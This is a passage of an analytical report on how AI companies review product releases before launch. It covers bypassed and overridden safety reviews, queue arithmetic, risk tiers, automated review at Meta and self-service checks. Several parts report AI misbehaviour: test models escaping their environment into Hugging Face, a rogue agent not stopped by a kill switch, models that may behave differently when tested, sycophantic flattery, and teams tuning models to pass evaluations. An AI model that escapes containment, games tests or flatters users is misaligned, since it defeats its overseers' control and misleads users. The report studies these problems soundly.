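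Testimony against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in the Musk lawsuit described a more serious version. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, because Musk's lawyer alleged in court that Altman had released that model without a safety review and falsely said it didn't need one.

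The lawyer put this allegation to David Schizer, an expert on non-profit organisations whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. He was assuming the allegation was true, so his answer is not evidence for it. Murati's testimony is stronger evidence because she was part of the conversation, although it is still one person's account.

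If Murati's account is right, the false claim would have been hard for anyone else to catch, because a product team usually has no reason to doubt a chief executive who says the lawyers have approved an exemption. A written exemption signed by the lawyer who granted it would let staff check such a claim in minutes.

OpenAI's board had similar trouble finding out what the safety board had approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that the board had heard a group of features had all been through the process, but board member Helen Toner discovered that only one had. It also reports that Altman did not tell the board about Microsoft's test in India. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions", according to *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024). OpenAI replied that an independent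 review had found that worries about product safety were not behind the board's decision to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The reply did not address whether the board's information was accurate.

### Changing a product after approval

AI products are unusually easy to change after a review. Anyone with access to a chatbot's system prompt can alter its behaviour for millions of people in a few minutes, without retraining the model or writing any code.

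At about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI changed the prompt for Grok, the chatbot that answers users on X, and Grok began to talk about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI's rules required a review of prompt changes, but the company said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that somebody had "circumvented" the process. It called the change unauthorised and said it had violated xAI's policies and "core values".

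xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to prevent employees from changing prompts without a review. It also said it would set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock, and it began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could examine every change. One of the published instructions told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", Newsday reported. Publishing the prompts makes an unauthorised change easier to spot afterwards, provided that the published text is always the one in use.

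xAI had given a similar explanation for an earlier incident in February, when it blamed a former OpenAI employee for an unauthorised prompt change, as The Decoder reported. Having two such incidents in three months suggests that the review was more of a convention than a technical barrier, and that the company did not fix this the first time. xAI did not say who made the May change, how that person avoided the review, or what the motive was.

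Nothing in xAI's account suggests that impatience with a queue was the reason for the bypass. Someone who wants to insert a political message into a chatbot would try to avoid even a five-minute review, since the reviewer would presumably reject the change. Shorter queues help with teams that expect to pass, but stopping people who expect to fail requires a system that prevents anyone from publishing a change alone.

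Changes made with good intentions can escape review in the same way. A product team might give an approved assistant access to a user's calendar, or let it remember earlier conversations, without thinking of either as a new release. The assistant in use would then differ from the one the reviewers approved. Companies can at least record which version each review covered, so that anyone can see what has changed since.

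### Building a private substitute

If the central test takes too long, a product team may write its own. This is often sensible, as it was for Microsoft's image-generator team, which used its own tests alongside the central ones. A team bypasses the gate if the rules require the central test and it uses results from its own test instead. None of the five cases clearly involved this, perhaps because a team that writes its own test looks diligent and gives outsiders little reason to complain.

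A team that runs its own test can adjust or repeat it until the product passes. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, and the rules allow at most two harmful answers in 100 attempts. The model has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. If the team runs the test five times and reports only the best result, that chance rises to 47%. Even an honest team might blame a bad result on a badly worded question, change the question and try again, but never do the same after a good result.

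A central team could fall into the same habit, but it has less reason to want any particular product to pass. It can also agree in advance how many times to run a test and keep a record of every attempt.

### Going ahead despite a warning

In the last two cases, people raised a concern before anything went wrong, but others decided to proceed. In one of them, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

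OpenAI's usual process included automated evaluations, a trial with a small number of users, and what it calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge its behaviour. The evaluations looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the update, but OpenAI later said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off". The company had no specific test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. It gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results than to the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

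This was a mild override. The testers felt that something was wrong, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they asked the company to stop the launch. Testers may have felt the same way about other updates that turned out to be fine. OpenAI has not said how often that happens, so outsiders can't tell how much weight the warning deserved at the time.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and the user trial over the testers. A trial that measures whether people like a model is a poor way to detect flattery, because people tend to like flattery. According to The Decoder, the flattery came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened earlier protections against excessive agreeableness. The training and the trial both relied on users' approval,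 so the trial was likely to miss the fault that the training had introduced.

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour would block future launches. It could explain in detail why it had gone ahead with the earlier launch because testers had given their opinion and someone had considered it. xAI could say much less about why nobody stopped its prompt change, because the change had skipped review.

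The other warning came from two OpenAI employees, who emailed senior executives because they worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to a New York Times report of September 2026 carried by DT Next. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. In July 2026, some months after the emails, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* examined the incident.

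OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. OpenAI has since changed its controls over testing.

This case is harder to classify than the others. The Times saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the employees raised the problem and that executives put the schedule first. But the report does not identify a rule that required more monitoring, so the decision was not clearly a bypass. It resembles an override, except that the two employees apparently were not acting as official reviewers. Their warning had no formal place in the process, and the executives did not have to record a reason for not acting on it.

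The report also does not prove that more monitoring would have prevented the breach. That would depend on what the employees had asked for and whether anyone would have seen the warning signs in time. Other employees told the newspaper that for months the company had dismissed similar questions or acted on them too slowly. They may have been the people most inclined to complain, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the emails support at least part of what they said.

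In the incentive model, a product team weighs the downsides for itself and decides whether to skip a review. In the GPT-4o and monitoring cases, people who could set the schedule themselves made the decision. A shorter queue would have made little difference, because OpenAI had the testers' opinion before it released the GPT-4o update, and the two employees had sent their warning months before the breach.

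## Do central approvals make releases safer?

A review that product teams never bypass is still useless if the reviewers rarely find anything. Surveys of software companies since 2014 suggest that requiring approval from outside the team slows releases without lowering their failure rate. Investigators of two aerospace disasters came close to the opposite conclusion, that the people checking the work were not independent enough of the people trying to finish it.

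### What the surveys found

The surveys mostly concern change advisory boards, committees that approve changes to a company's software before they go live. More than 9,200 people answered the 2014 survey, according to Microsoft's *happy happier devops*. Jez Humble, one of the researchers, reported in Continuous Delivery's *the 2014 state of devops report is here* (2014) that companies that relied on an outside body, rather than on colleagues reviewing each other's code, delivered changes much more slowly and gained almost no stability.

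*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, compared four approaches to approving software changes. According to *Management Practices for Software*, a set of notes on the book, companies performed better if colleagues reviewed changes or if there was no approval process, and worse if an outside body had to approve every change. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes had no significant link with performance. A passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* adds that outside approval was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed.

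The researchers' programme, DORA, became part of Google in 2018. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) examined approval again by surveying almost 1,000 people. It sorted respondents into elite, high, medium and low performers using four measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Elite performers | Low performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | How often changes reach users | Several times a day | Between once a month and once every six months |
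| Lead time | Time from finished code to code running for users | Less than a day | One to six months |
| Time to restore service | Time to recover from an incident that affects users | Less than an hour | One week to one month |
| Change failure rate | Share of changes that damage the service and need a fix or a return to the old version | 0–15% | 46–60% |

DORA found that people whose companies required an outside body or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. It also tested for a link between formal approval and fewer failed changes, and found no evidence of one. People who clearly understood their company's approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be elite performers.

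DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them together. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of containing a fault. If a team releases 20 changes separately, one release in 50 will fail on average. If it releases them together, the chance of at least one fault in the release is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Bundling doesn't add faults, but when a bundled release fails, the team has to search 20 changes to find the cause.

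Other surveys have similar findings. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that good change management was associated with much better availability (the share of time services are running), but sending every change to a board was not. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) associates effective change management with automated testing and less manual approval.

The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, found that the boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some firms' boards rejected none in 2019. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) concludes from this that the boards were not a real control, but the approval rates don't prove that. A board may get a risky change fixed before it votes, and rejecting even one major change in ten could prevent a lot of damage. Still,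 a board that rejects nothing should at least be able to point to changes it improved.

DORA does agree that no one person should control a change from start to finish, and it recommends that a colleague on the same team approve each change. Under that rule, nobody at xAI could have changed Grok's prompt alone. DORA's *streamlining change approval* also recommends extra scrutiny for high-risk changes, and lists treating all changes alike as a common mistake.

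### Central tools have costs too

An internal platform can include checks in the tools that developers already use, so nobody has to wait for a committee. The results for platforms are better than for approval boards, but still mixed. In DORA's 2024 survey, people who used an internal platform reported 8% higher individual productivity and 10% better team performance, according to OpsLevel, which sells platform tools. DORA (2024) also found that team productivity was 6% higher where a dedicated team ran the platform.

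However, platform users delivered about 8% fewer changes and their changes were 14% less stable, meaning more of them failed or needed rework. DORA wasn't sure why. Every change may have had to pass through more automated steps, each adding a little delay. Developers may have taken more risks because the platform made mistakes easy to fix, or the platform's tests may have been too weak. Or teams may have built platforms to fix software that was already unstable.

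DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based on a 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people. By then 90% of organisations had a platform, so DORA looked at how good the platforms were. It scored each one by how many of 12 desirable characteristics the respondent said it had, such as being easy to use or helping to build secure applications. Using AI was strongly linked to better organisational performance where the platform scored high, but made almost no difference where it scored low.

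Better platforms were still associated with slightly more instability, which DORA now measured by the share of releases needing immediate repair and the share that were unplanned responses to an incident. AI use was also associated with faster delivery and more instability. DORA considers the extra instability acceptable because a good platform makes recovery quick and easy, and the organisations did better overall. That reasoning is sound for a web page that fails to load for ten minutes, but it depends on being able to recover, and the survey did not cover how the failures affected users.

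### How far to trust the surveys

Some of the link between approval and slow delivery exists by definition, because the days a change spends waiting for a board count towards its lead time. The 2.6 figure is also less alarming than it sounds, because low performers made up only 12% of the 2019 respondents, or about 120 people. If half of all respondents had worked under formal approval, about 17% of that half would have been low performers, compared with 7% of the rest.

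The more important result is that approvals were not linked to fewer failures, but it is harder to interpret. DORA says that organisations often add approvals after something has gone wrong. Suppose that, without a board, 30% of changes would fail at badly run companies and 10% at well-run ones. Only the badly run companies set up boards, and the boards prevent two-thirds of their failures. Both groups would then have a failure rate of 10%, and a survey would show no benefit from the boards. If the boards prevented only a third of the failures, the companies with boards would have twice the failure rate of those without.

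The bias could also be in the opposite direction, if cautious companies both tested more and had boards. DORA checked some alternative explanations. Industry made no difference except in retail, so the results probably don't just reflect banks and government agencies with old software and compulsory approvals. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees did worse, which DORA attributes partly to heavy approval processes and partly to software whose parts depend closely on each other. Such software could slow a company down whether or not it had a board.

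All of these answers came from employees describing their own workplaces. In 2025, DORA found that developers' overall impression of a platform strongly affected how they rated each of its features. Developers who like working at a company may also overrate its performance, which would make the link between good platforms and good results look stronger than it is.

DORA calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth, because nearly 40% of its 2025 respondents belonged to groups that did well on both. Another 15% were in a group it calls "stable and methodical", with reliable systems, high-quality work and slow delivery. So both fast and slow companies can be reliable. Pushing a weak team to speed up may make it less reliable. In Puppet and DORA's *2017 State of DevOps Report*, low performers had begun releasing more often but had higher failure rates and took longer to recover. The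 researchers suspected that pressure to release had led these teams to neglect quality.

The biggest difficulty in applying these results to AI safety is that the change failure rate counts every failure equally. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year and 100 of them fail, including one that exposes every customer's medical records. If reviewers had stopped that change, the failure rate would have fallen from 10% to 9.9%, a difference no survey of this kind could detect. DORA's 2019 figures are also grouped into broad bands, so a company that cut its failure rate from 14% to 2% would stay in the same band.

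Evidence about approval boards also applies less well to good safety teams. Board members often aren't closely involved with the software and, as DORA points out, may not understand what a change will do. Microsoft's AI Red Team, by contrast, attacks the product and can find faults nobody knew about. The surveys are good evidence against committees that mainly read forms, but much weaker evidence against reviewers who run their own tests.

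### When nobody can undo the mistake

Developers usually fix a failed software change by restoring the old version. OpenAI could do this when an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, because the model ran on the company's servers. It could not have done so if it had published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can copy published weights, run them privately and train the model further to remove its refusals. If someone later finds a dangerous ability, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make people delete the old one.

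A company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it, but can't undo everything the model has done. OpenAI could shut down the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems, but that would not undo the copying of any data they had taken. Harm may also go unnoticed for some time. If an assistant gives subtly bad medical advice, months may pass before anyone connects the advice with the patients it harmed.

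Other industries have more experience with irreversible failures. The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch and made a hole in it. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers never obtained them.

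Later that year, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the managers who granted exceptions to the shuttle's technical requirements also had to meet its schedule and budget. It recommended an independent technical authority that alone could grant such exceptions, decide which events counted as abnormal and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

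NASA already held many reviews before each launch, so the Columbia accident supports making reviewers independent more than it supports adding another review. DORA's surveys did not measure independence, and it is hard to prove that it worked at NASA. The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, but NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate there was a 68% chance that the next 22 would be safe anyway. NASA also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, which may have made the flights safer. Disasters this rare produce too little data for a statistical test, so the case for independence rests on what investigators learnt about how people made the decisions.

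The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX was closer to the federated arrangement, in which product teams test their own work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of that work on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

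Boeing had made MCAS more powerful late in the aircraft's development. According to a 2020 report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing gave the FAA no certification documents describing this change, and key FAA engineers said they hadn't known about it. Congressional investigators also found a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the respondents who worked on the FAA's behalf reported potential "undue pressure".

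The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, and it could not have hired enough engineers to do all of it itself. The 737 MAX is therefore weak evidence against delegation in general. The more specific failure was that people outside Boeing had outdated knowledge of MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software. An AI company has the same problem when a product team changes an assistant after its review.

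### Robinson's case for redundancy

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October 2026, after three and a half years. He had helped draft the *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that the time for trial and error was over and that AI companies should learn from nuclear power stations and busy airports.

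These places have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster, according to a passage quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Other safeguards should catch the error before anyone gets hurt.

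Adding independent checks can greatly reduce the number of serious faults that get through. If one check misses 10% of them and a second, independent check also misses 10%, only 1% get past both, and a third such check reduces that to 0.1%. But this works only if the checks tend to miss different faults. If the second reviewer repeats the product team's tests, nearly all of the 10% will still get through.

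Robinson told WBOI that releasing products and fixing them later had worked well for chatbots, but that agents which act in the world need far more care. He was most worried about losing control of an AI system, though he thought this was probably still some way off. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes his argument that an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any single nuclear meltdown. He also pointed to recent failures, including the Hugging Face breach and a "kill switch" that did not stop a rogue agent.

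OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. A spokesperson said the company did not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. OpenAI had just cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results, which supports that part of the reply. But one case where testing worked doesn't address Robinson's complaint, which was about what happens when a test or a person misses something.

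His comparison also has a weakness, because engineers know well how reactors and aircraft fail, and neither behaves better when an inspector is watching. Robinson himself warned that the latest AI models may recognise a safety test, aim for a good score and then behave differently in real use. A slower review with more layers could miss this problem at every layer. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him asking for two changes: more reliance on safety experts from other fields, and new science, before companies build much more capable systems, to make sure that models choose safely when nobody is looking. Experts on nuclear power can share their safety experience, but they have never had to solve the problem of a system that behaves differently when it is being tested.

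### What gradual release can teach

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing systems step by step and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. The best argument for it is that users find problems that testers miss. Microsoft's review of 2,000 images would probably have missed a fault that appeared once in 10,000, but a small public trial that produced 100,000 images a day would have revealed it about ten times on the first day.

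Someone still has to notice those ten conversations. OpenAI tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group before launching it, but missed the problem because people liked the flattery. The ten users may also be harmed. That may be tolerable if the fault is a rude answer, which the company can correct before millions of people see it, but even one case of the model helping someone carry out a serious cyberattack is too many.

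Nuclear power and aviation also learnt by trial and error, and many of their rules exist because of fatal accidents. This partly supports OpenAI's case, because no industry worked out all its safety rules in advance. It also supports Robinson's, because those industries could survive their worst accidents and learn from them, whereas he fears an AI failure that nobody could reverse.

### When a review is worth the wait

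A rough calculation can show when each side is right. A central review prevents more harm than it costs if:

p × d × H > cost of the delay

Here p is the chance that the product team has missed a serious fault, d is the chance that the reviewers find it and get it fixed, and H is the harm it would otherwise do before the company could stop it. If the company can reverse the fault, H is the harm per day multiplied by the number of days it takes to notice the fault and withdraw the release. If it can't, H is all the harm the fault will ever do.

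In the earlier example, each day of delay cost $10,000 and the average review took four days, so the average review cost $40,000. The table uses that figure and assumes a 5% chance that the team has missed something serious. The amounts of harm are invented.

| Release | Harm if nobody finds the fault first (H) | Chance that reviewers find it (d) | Expected harm prevented | Worth $40,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
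| A fault costs users $20,000 a day, and the company withdraws it after two days | $40,000 | 50% | $1,000 | No |
| The same fault goes unnoticed for 200 days | $4 million | 50% | $100,000 | Yes |
| The company publishes weights with a dangerous ability | $100 million | 50% | $2.5 million | Yes |
| The same weights, but reviewers mostly repeat the team's own tests | $100 million | 0.5% | $25,000 | No |

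DORA's advice fits the first row. The Claude Code instruction that Anthropic withdrew after four days belongs there too, because the damage was small, users noticed it and the company could undo it. A review by outsiders would have had to be very quick to be worthwhile. In the second row, the fault does no more damage per day, but the company takes longer to notice it. A review pays for itself there, but it would not if it took 20 days, because the delay would then cost $200,000.

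Robinson's argument fits the third row, where the worst outcome is enormous and irreversible. The fourth row has the same danger, but the review is nearly worthless. The sensible response there would be to find reviewers with different tests or knowledge, or to hold the weights back until someone can test them properly, rather than publish them without a review.

Companies will tend to underestimate H, because delays hurt the company while most of the harm from a cyberattack or a dangerous model falls on people outside it. They also have little evidence about d. A company could measure d by hiding known faults in some of the releases it sends for review and counting how many the reviewers find.

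## Which designs shorten the queue without weakening the check?

Review matters far more for some releases than for others, so a company can most safely save reviewers' time on the releases that could do the least harm. It can also automate part of the review, move some of the work into product groups, or change when releases arrive and how quickly they roll out. Each of these designs addresses a particular cause of delay, but each also creates a new way for faults to reach users.

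### Risk tiers

A risk tier is a group of releases that get the same depth of review because their expected harm is similar. The company writes down what puts a release in each tier and keeps its scarcest reviewers for the highest tier.

In the twenty-team example, when teams submit 1.2 releases a day and the reviewers can finish 1.25, a release spends an average of 20 days in review. Suppose half of the releases are low-risk and need 0.4 days of review, while the rest need 1.2 days. The average review still takes 0.8 days. If the company lets the low-risk half go ahead after automated tests, the reviewers receive only 0.6 releases a day, and a naive calculation gives 1/(1.25 − 0.6) = 1.5 days. But the reviewers have lost the easy half of their work. Each remaining review takes 1.2 days, so they can finish only 0.833 a day, and the average time in review is:

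1/(0.833 − 0.6) ≈ 4.3 days

The low tier removes half of the releases but only a quarter of the work. That makes a large difference because the reviewers had been so close to their limit. The 20-day figure understates the delay under the old arrangement, since mixing short and long reviews makes review times more variable, and Kingman's formula then gives about 25 days. The improvement may not last, because if the number of releases rose by another 30%, the average for the higher tier would climb back to about 19 days.

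In a year of 240 working days, 144 releases would skip human review. If 2% of those belonged in the higher tier, about three risky releases a year would reach users without human review. A spot check of one in ten low-risk releases would have only about a one-in-four chance of including any of the three.

Even so, tiering can be worth a few mistakes. At $10,000 for each day of delay, the time saved is worth about $51 million a year. Suppose, as before, a 5% chance that a team has missed a serious fault and a 50% chance that reviewers would find it. The potential harm from a fault in each of the three misplaced releases would have to be nearly $700 million before tiering cost more than it saved. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* deals with harms hundreds of times larger, so a company that builds models capable of such harm needs fixed rules that keep them out of the low tier, whatever the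 product team says about them.

Human reviewers could also briefly check every low-risk release. If each check took a tenth of a day and reviewers always did these checks first, a low-risk release would take about one day and a higher-risk one about 5.4 days.

Google's launch engineers adopted tiered reviews to keep up with a growing number of launches. The company's engineering staff was doubling every year, and a new launch engineer needed about six months of training. The team averaged five people and handled more than 1,500 launches in three and a half years. Google counted a launch as low-risk if, for example, it needed no new server program and would raise traffic by less than 10%. These launches got an almost trivial checklist, and by 2008 they made up 30% of reviews. Even so, by 2009 the difficulty of launching a small new service at Google "had become a legend".

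Google's tests for low risk were facts that anyone could check. AI companies have a harder time finding such facts, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. The instruction that made Claude Code worse was a few words long. It would be better to ask what data the product can reach, what it can do without asking, how many other products share the model, and whether the company can undo the release. Microsoft's questionnaire works roughly this way, but the people who answer it want to release the product.

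### Automated review at Meta

Meta used to have people review nearly every new feature for risks to privacy, children and the accuracy of what users see. These reviewers had to approve an update before it went out to billions of users. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* reported, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these reviews.

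Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has done it. People still review some projects, for instance if the risks are new or the team wants more feedback, but according to NPR the product team decides whether a project gets that review.

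Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and their employer doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. Krieger thought automation could streamline the reviews but that quality would suffer if Meta pushed it too far. Another former employee said moving faster seemed almost self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly found problems the company should have taken more seriously. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, went further, arguing that AI was not suited to the task.

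Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents NPR saw showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in an interview with IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. According to Sherman, people write the rules in advance, for example on when a product must delete data, and software applies them. A person looks at any problem the software flags and anything the rules don't cover.

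The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Sherman suggested, because people can write all the rules while nobody looks at a typical release. This should work well for a routine question, such as how long to keep a user's location data, but much less well for a risk that nobody thought of when writing the rules. The software can pass that risk to a person only if the team's answers show that the product is unusual.

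Meta cut jobs from its risk organisation in October 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number at more than 100 and quotes an internal memo saying that automation had made reviews more accurate and that "we don't need as many roles". Radical Compliance did not know the total size of these teams, and suspected that Meta might simply have been trimming staff after years of rapid hiring.

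Job cuts like these can bring the queue back, because automation helps with difficult cases only if the company keeps enough people to deal with them. In the tiering example, the reviewers are busy 72% of the time once the low-risk releases have left the queue, and a manager might see that as a reason to cut a quarter of the reviewers. The rest would be busy 96% of the time, as they were before tiering, but on longer reviews. The average time in review would rise from 4.3 days to 40.

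By March 2026, Meta was describing the system in more detail. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, said that Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year and that experts used to spend hours gathering information before starting one. AI now fills in much of the paperwork, looks for problems while engineers write the code, and tracks changes in data protection law. Manual work is meant to be "the fallback — not the default". In most cases AI makes a first pass, while experts check it for accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact problems.

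Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, doesn't say whether the experts check every automated assessment or only a sample. Checking all of them would be feasible. If there were 27,000 a year and each took 15 minutes to check, the work would take about four full-time staff. Fifteen minutes is long enough to notice a wrong answer on a form, but probably too short to work out which questions are missing from it.

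Meta is large enough that its audits could be very informative. If 2% of 27,000 automated assessments were wrong, a random audit of 1,000 would find about 20 errors, enough for a fair estimate of the error rate. Protti calls the results "dramatically better" but doesn't give an error rate. Meta has published comparable figures for a different task, using AI to decide which posts break its rules. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the company said its language models made 13% fewer errors than people did on that task. One insider objected that the models still removed harmless posts and had too little oversight.

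A questionnaire could easily miss the kind of problem found in Muse, the AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026. A Reuters investigation found that the agent could read encrypted Signal messages on Android phones through its permission to see notifications (*Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, The Straits Times). A product team could truthfully answer that users had granted that permission, but a reviewer might still ask whether users understood what it allowed. Meta called the examples Reuters found "isolated incidents". They are weak evidence about automated review in general, because a launch as large as Muse may well have gone to human reviewers too.

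### Checks that teams run themselves

A self-service check is a test that a product team runs with central tools, without waiting for central staff. Netflix's security team built much of its work around this idea. Jason Chan, who led the team until 2021, came from VMware, which updated its online services once a month. As Chan recalls in *Security for High Velocity Engineering*, each release required 12 to 18 hours of downtime, 50 to 60 people in a room and a document of more than 100 pages. Netflix was already releasing code dozens of times a day when he arrived in 2011, so he could not use that process there.

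Chan compares the usual security review to a toll booth, where every car has to stop. He wanted something more like a guardrail, which keeps cars on the road without slowing them down. Netflix called the result a "paved road", a set of well-supported tools that solve common problems safely and that engineers use because they are easier than the alternatives. For example, developers kept leaving passwords and other secrets in their code. Chan's team held off reporting these faults because it had no good solution to offer and each developer would have invented a poor one. It adapted an existing encryption tool to store the secrets, persuaded teams to adopt it, and only then began formal campaigns about the faults.

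A good paved road leaves less to review, because central staff examine the shared tool once and teams that use it don't have to prove the same point again. In a Netflix post quoted by Hasnain, in *The Show Must Go On*, the company said that a new application could be ready for the internet in a little under 10 minutes, and that automated setup and a lighter security review together saved developers days or even weeks. Those are Netflix's own figures, for applications "with no unusual security complications". Google similarly made its tools for gradual feature rollouts so robust that most changes made through them needed no launch engineer.

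Thomas (2022) told a security conference in *Productizing Security For Leverage and Scale* that attempts to build paved roads at Netflix and elsewhere could end in dead ends or "vaguely-gravel-like paths". Julia Knecht, who leads a security platform team at Netflix, stresses in SC Media's *How Product-Led Security Leads to Paved Roads* that a paved road has no effect until people use it, and that some teams will still need another route.

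Chan thinks a paved road has to be optional so that teams can experiment, but a safety check usually has to be mandatory. A company could require a result and let teams choose the method. For example, it could require every chatbot to resist a certain share of jailbreak attempts, and automatically clear those that did so on the central test. A team could use its own test instead, but a reviewer would have to examine that test first. Most teams would then have a good reason to use the central one.

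Companies can also run tests automatically whenever someone changes the product. The fifteenth edition of BSIMM, Black Duck's long-running study of software security, covered 121 organisations and found that this kind of event-driven testing had grown by 43%. Unlike a conventional program, a language model may give different results when the same test is repeated, which causes false alarms. If a company runs 50 evaluations on every change and each has a 1% chance of failing by bad luck, about 39% of harmless changes will fail at least one. Developers soon learn to rerun failed evaluations until they pass. To prevent this, the system can repeat a failed evaluation itself with many more prompts and count all the results.

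When every team can run a shared evaluation, every team can also tune its model to pass it. Suppose the evaluation has 200 prompts and a model gives harmful answers to ten of them. If the product team blocks those ten prompts, the model gets a perfect score, but it would still give about ten harmful answers on 200 new prompts of the same kind. The team may have done this in good faith, since engineers normally improve a product by fixing the failures they find.

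Central staff can detect this with a second, secret set of prompts that they run only before release. A model that fails none of the public prompts but ten of the secret ones has been fitted to the public set. Google DeepMind's evaluators withheld their assurance data from developers for a similar reason. Every secret result that a team sees gives it a hint about what the set contains, so the central team has to keep writing new prompts and running them before releases, even though self-service frees it from running routine tests.

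### Champions in product groups

Some reviews need judgement that shared tools cannot supply, but do not need a central expert. Champions within product teams, such as those Microsoft trains, can handle these reviews.

Software security teams have used champions for many years, and BSIMM has long tracked them. Security Boulevard's *BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019) reports that in the 2019 edition, the average company had 13 people in its central security group, about one for every 73 developers, and the average network of champions had 110. Among the highest-scoring companies, 86% had such a network. Synopsys reported that in a later edition, companies with champions scored 25% higher on average than those without.

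These figures show that companies with large security programmes tend to have champions, but not that champions prevent security failures, because a BSIMM score counts how many of nearly 130 security activities a company carries out, regardless of their results. The age of the programmes may also explain part of the difference. Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)* notes that companies with higher scores generally have older programmes, which have had more time to recruit champions and start other security activities.

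Champions shorten the wait only if they can put other work aside. If the central team in the twenty-team example has five people, a low-risk review that takes the whole team 0.4 days would take one person two days. With one champion per product team, each champion would receive a low-risk release about every 33 working days. A champion limited to one day a week on safety would take ten working days to finish a review, and occasional queueing would raise the average wait to about 14. A champion who could put other work aside would average about two. Either way, reviews would take up about 6% of the champion's working time, well below the 20% that one day a week provides.

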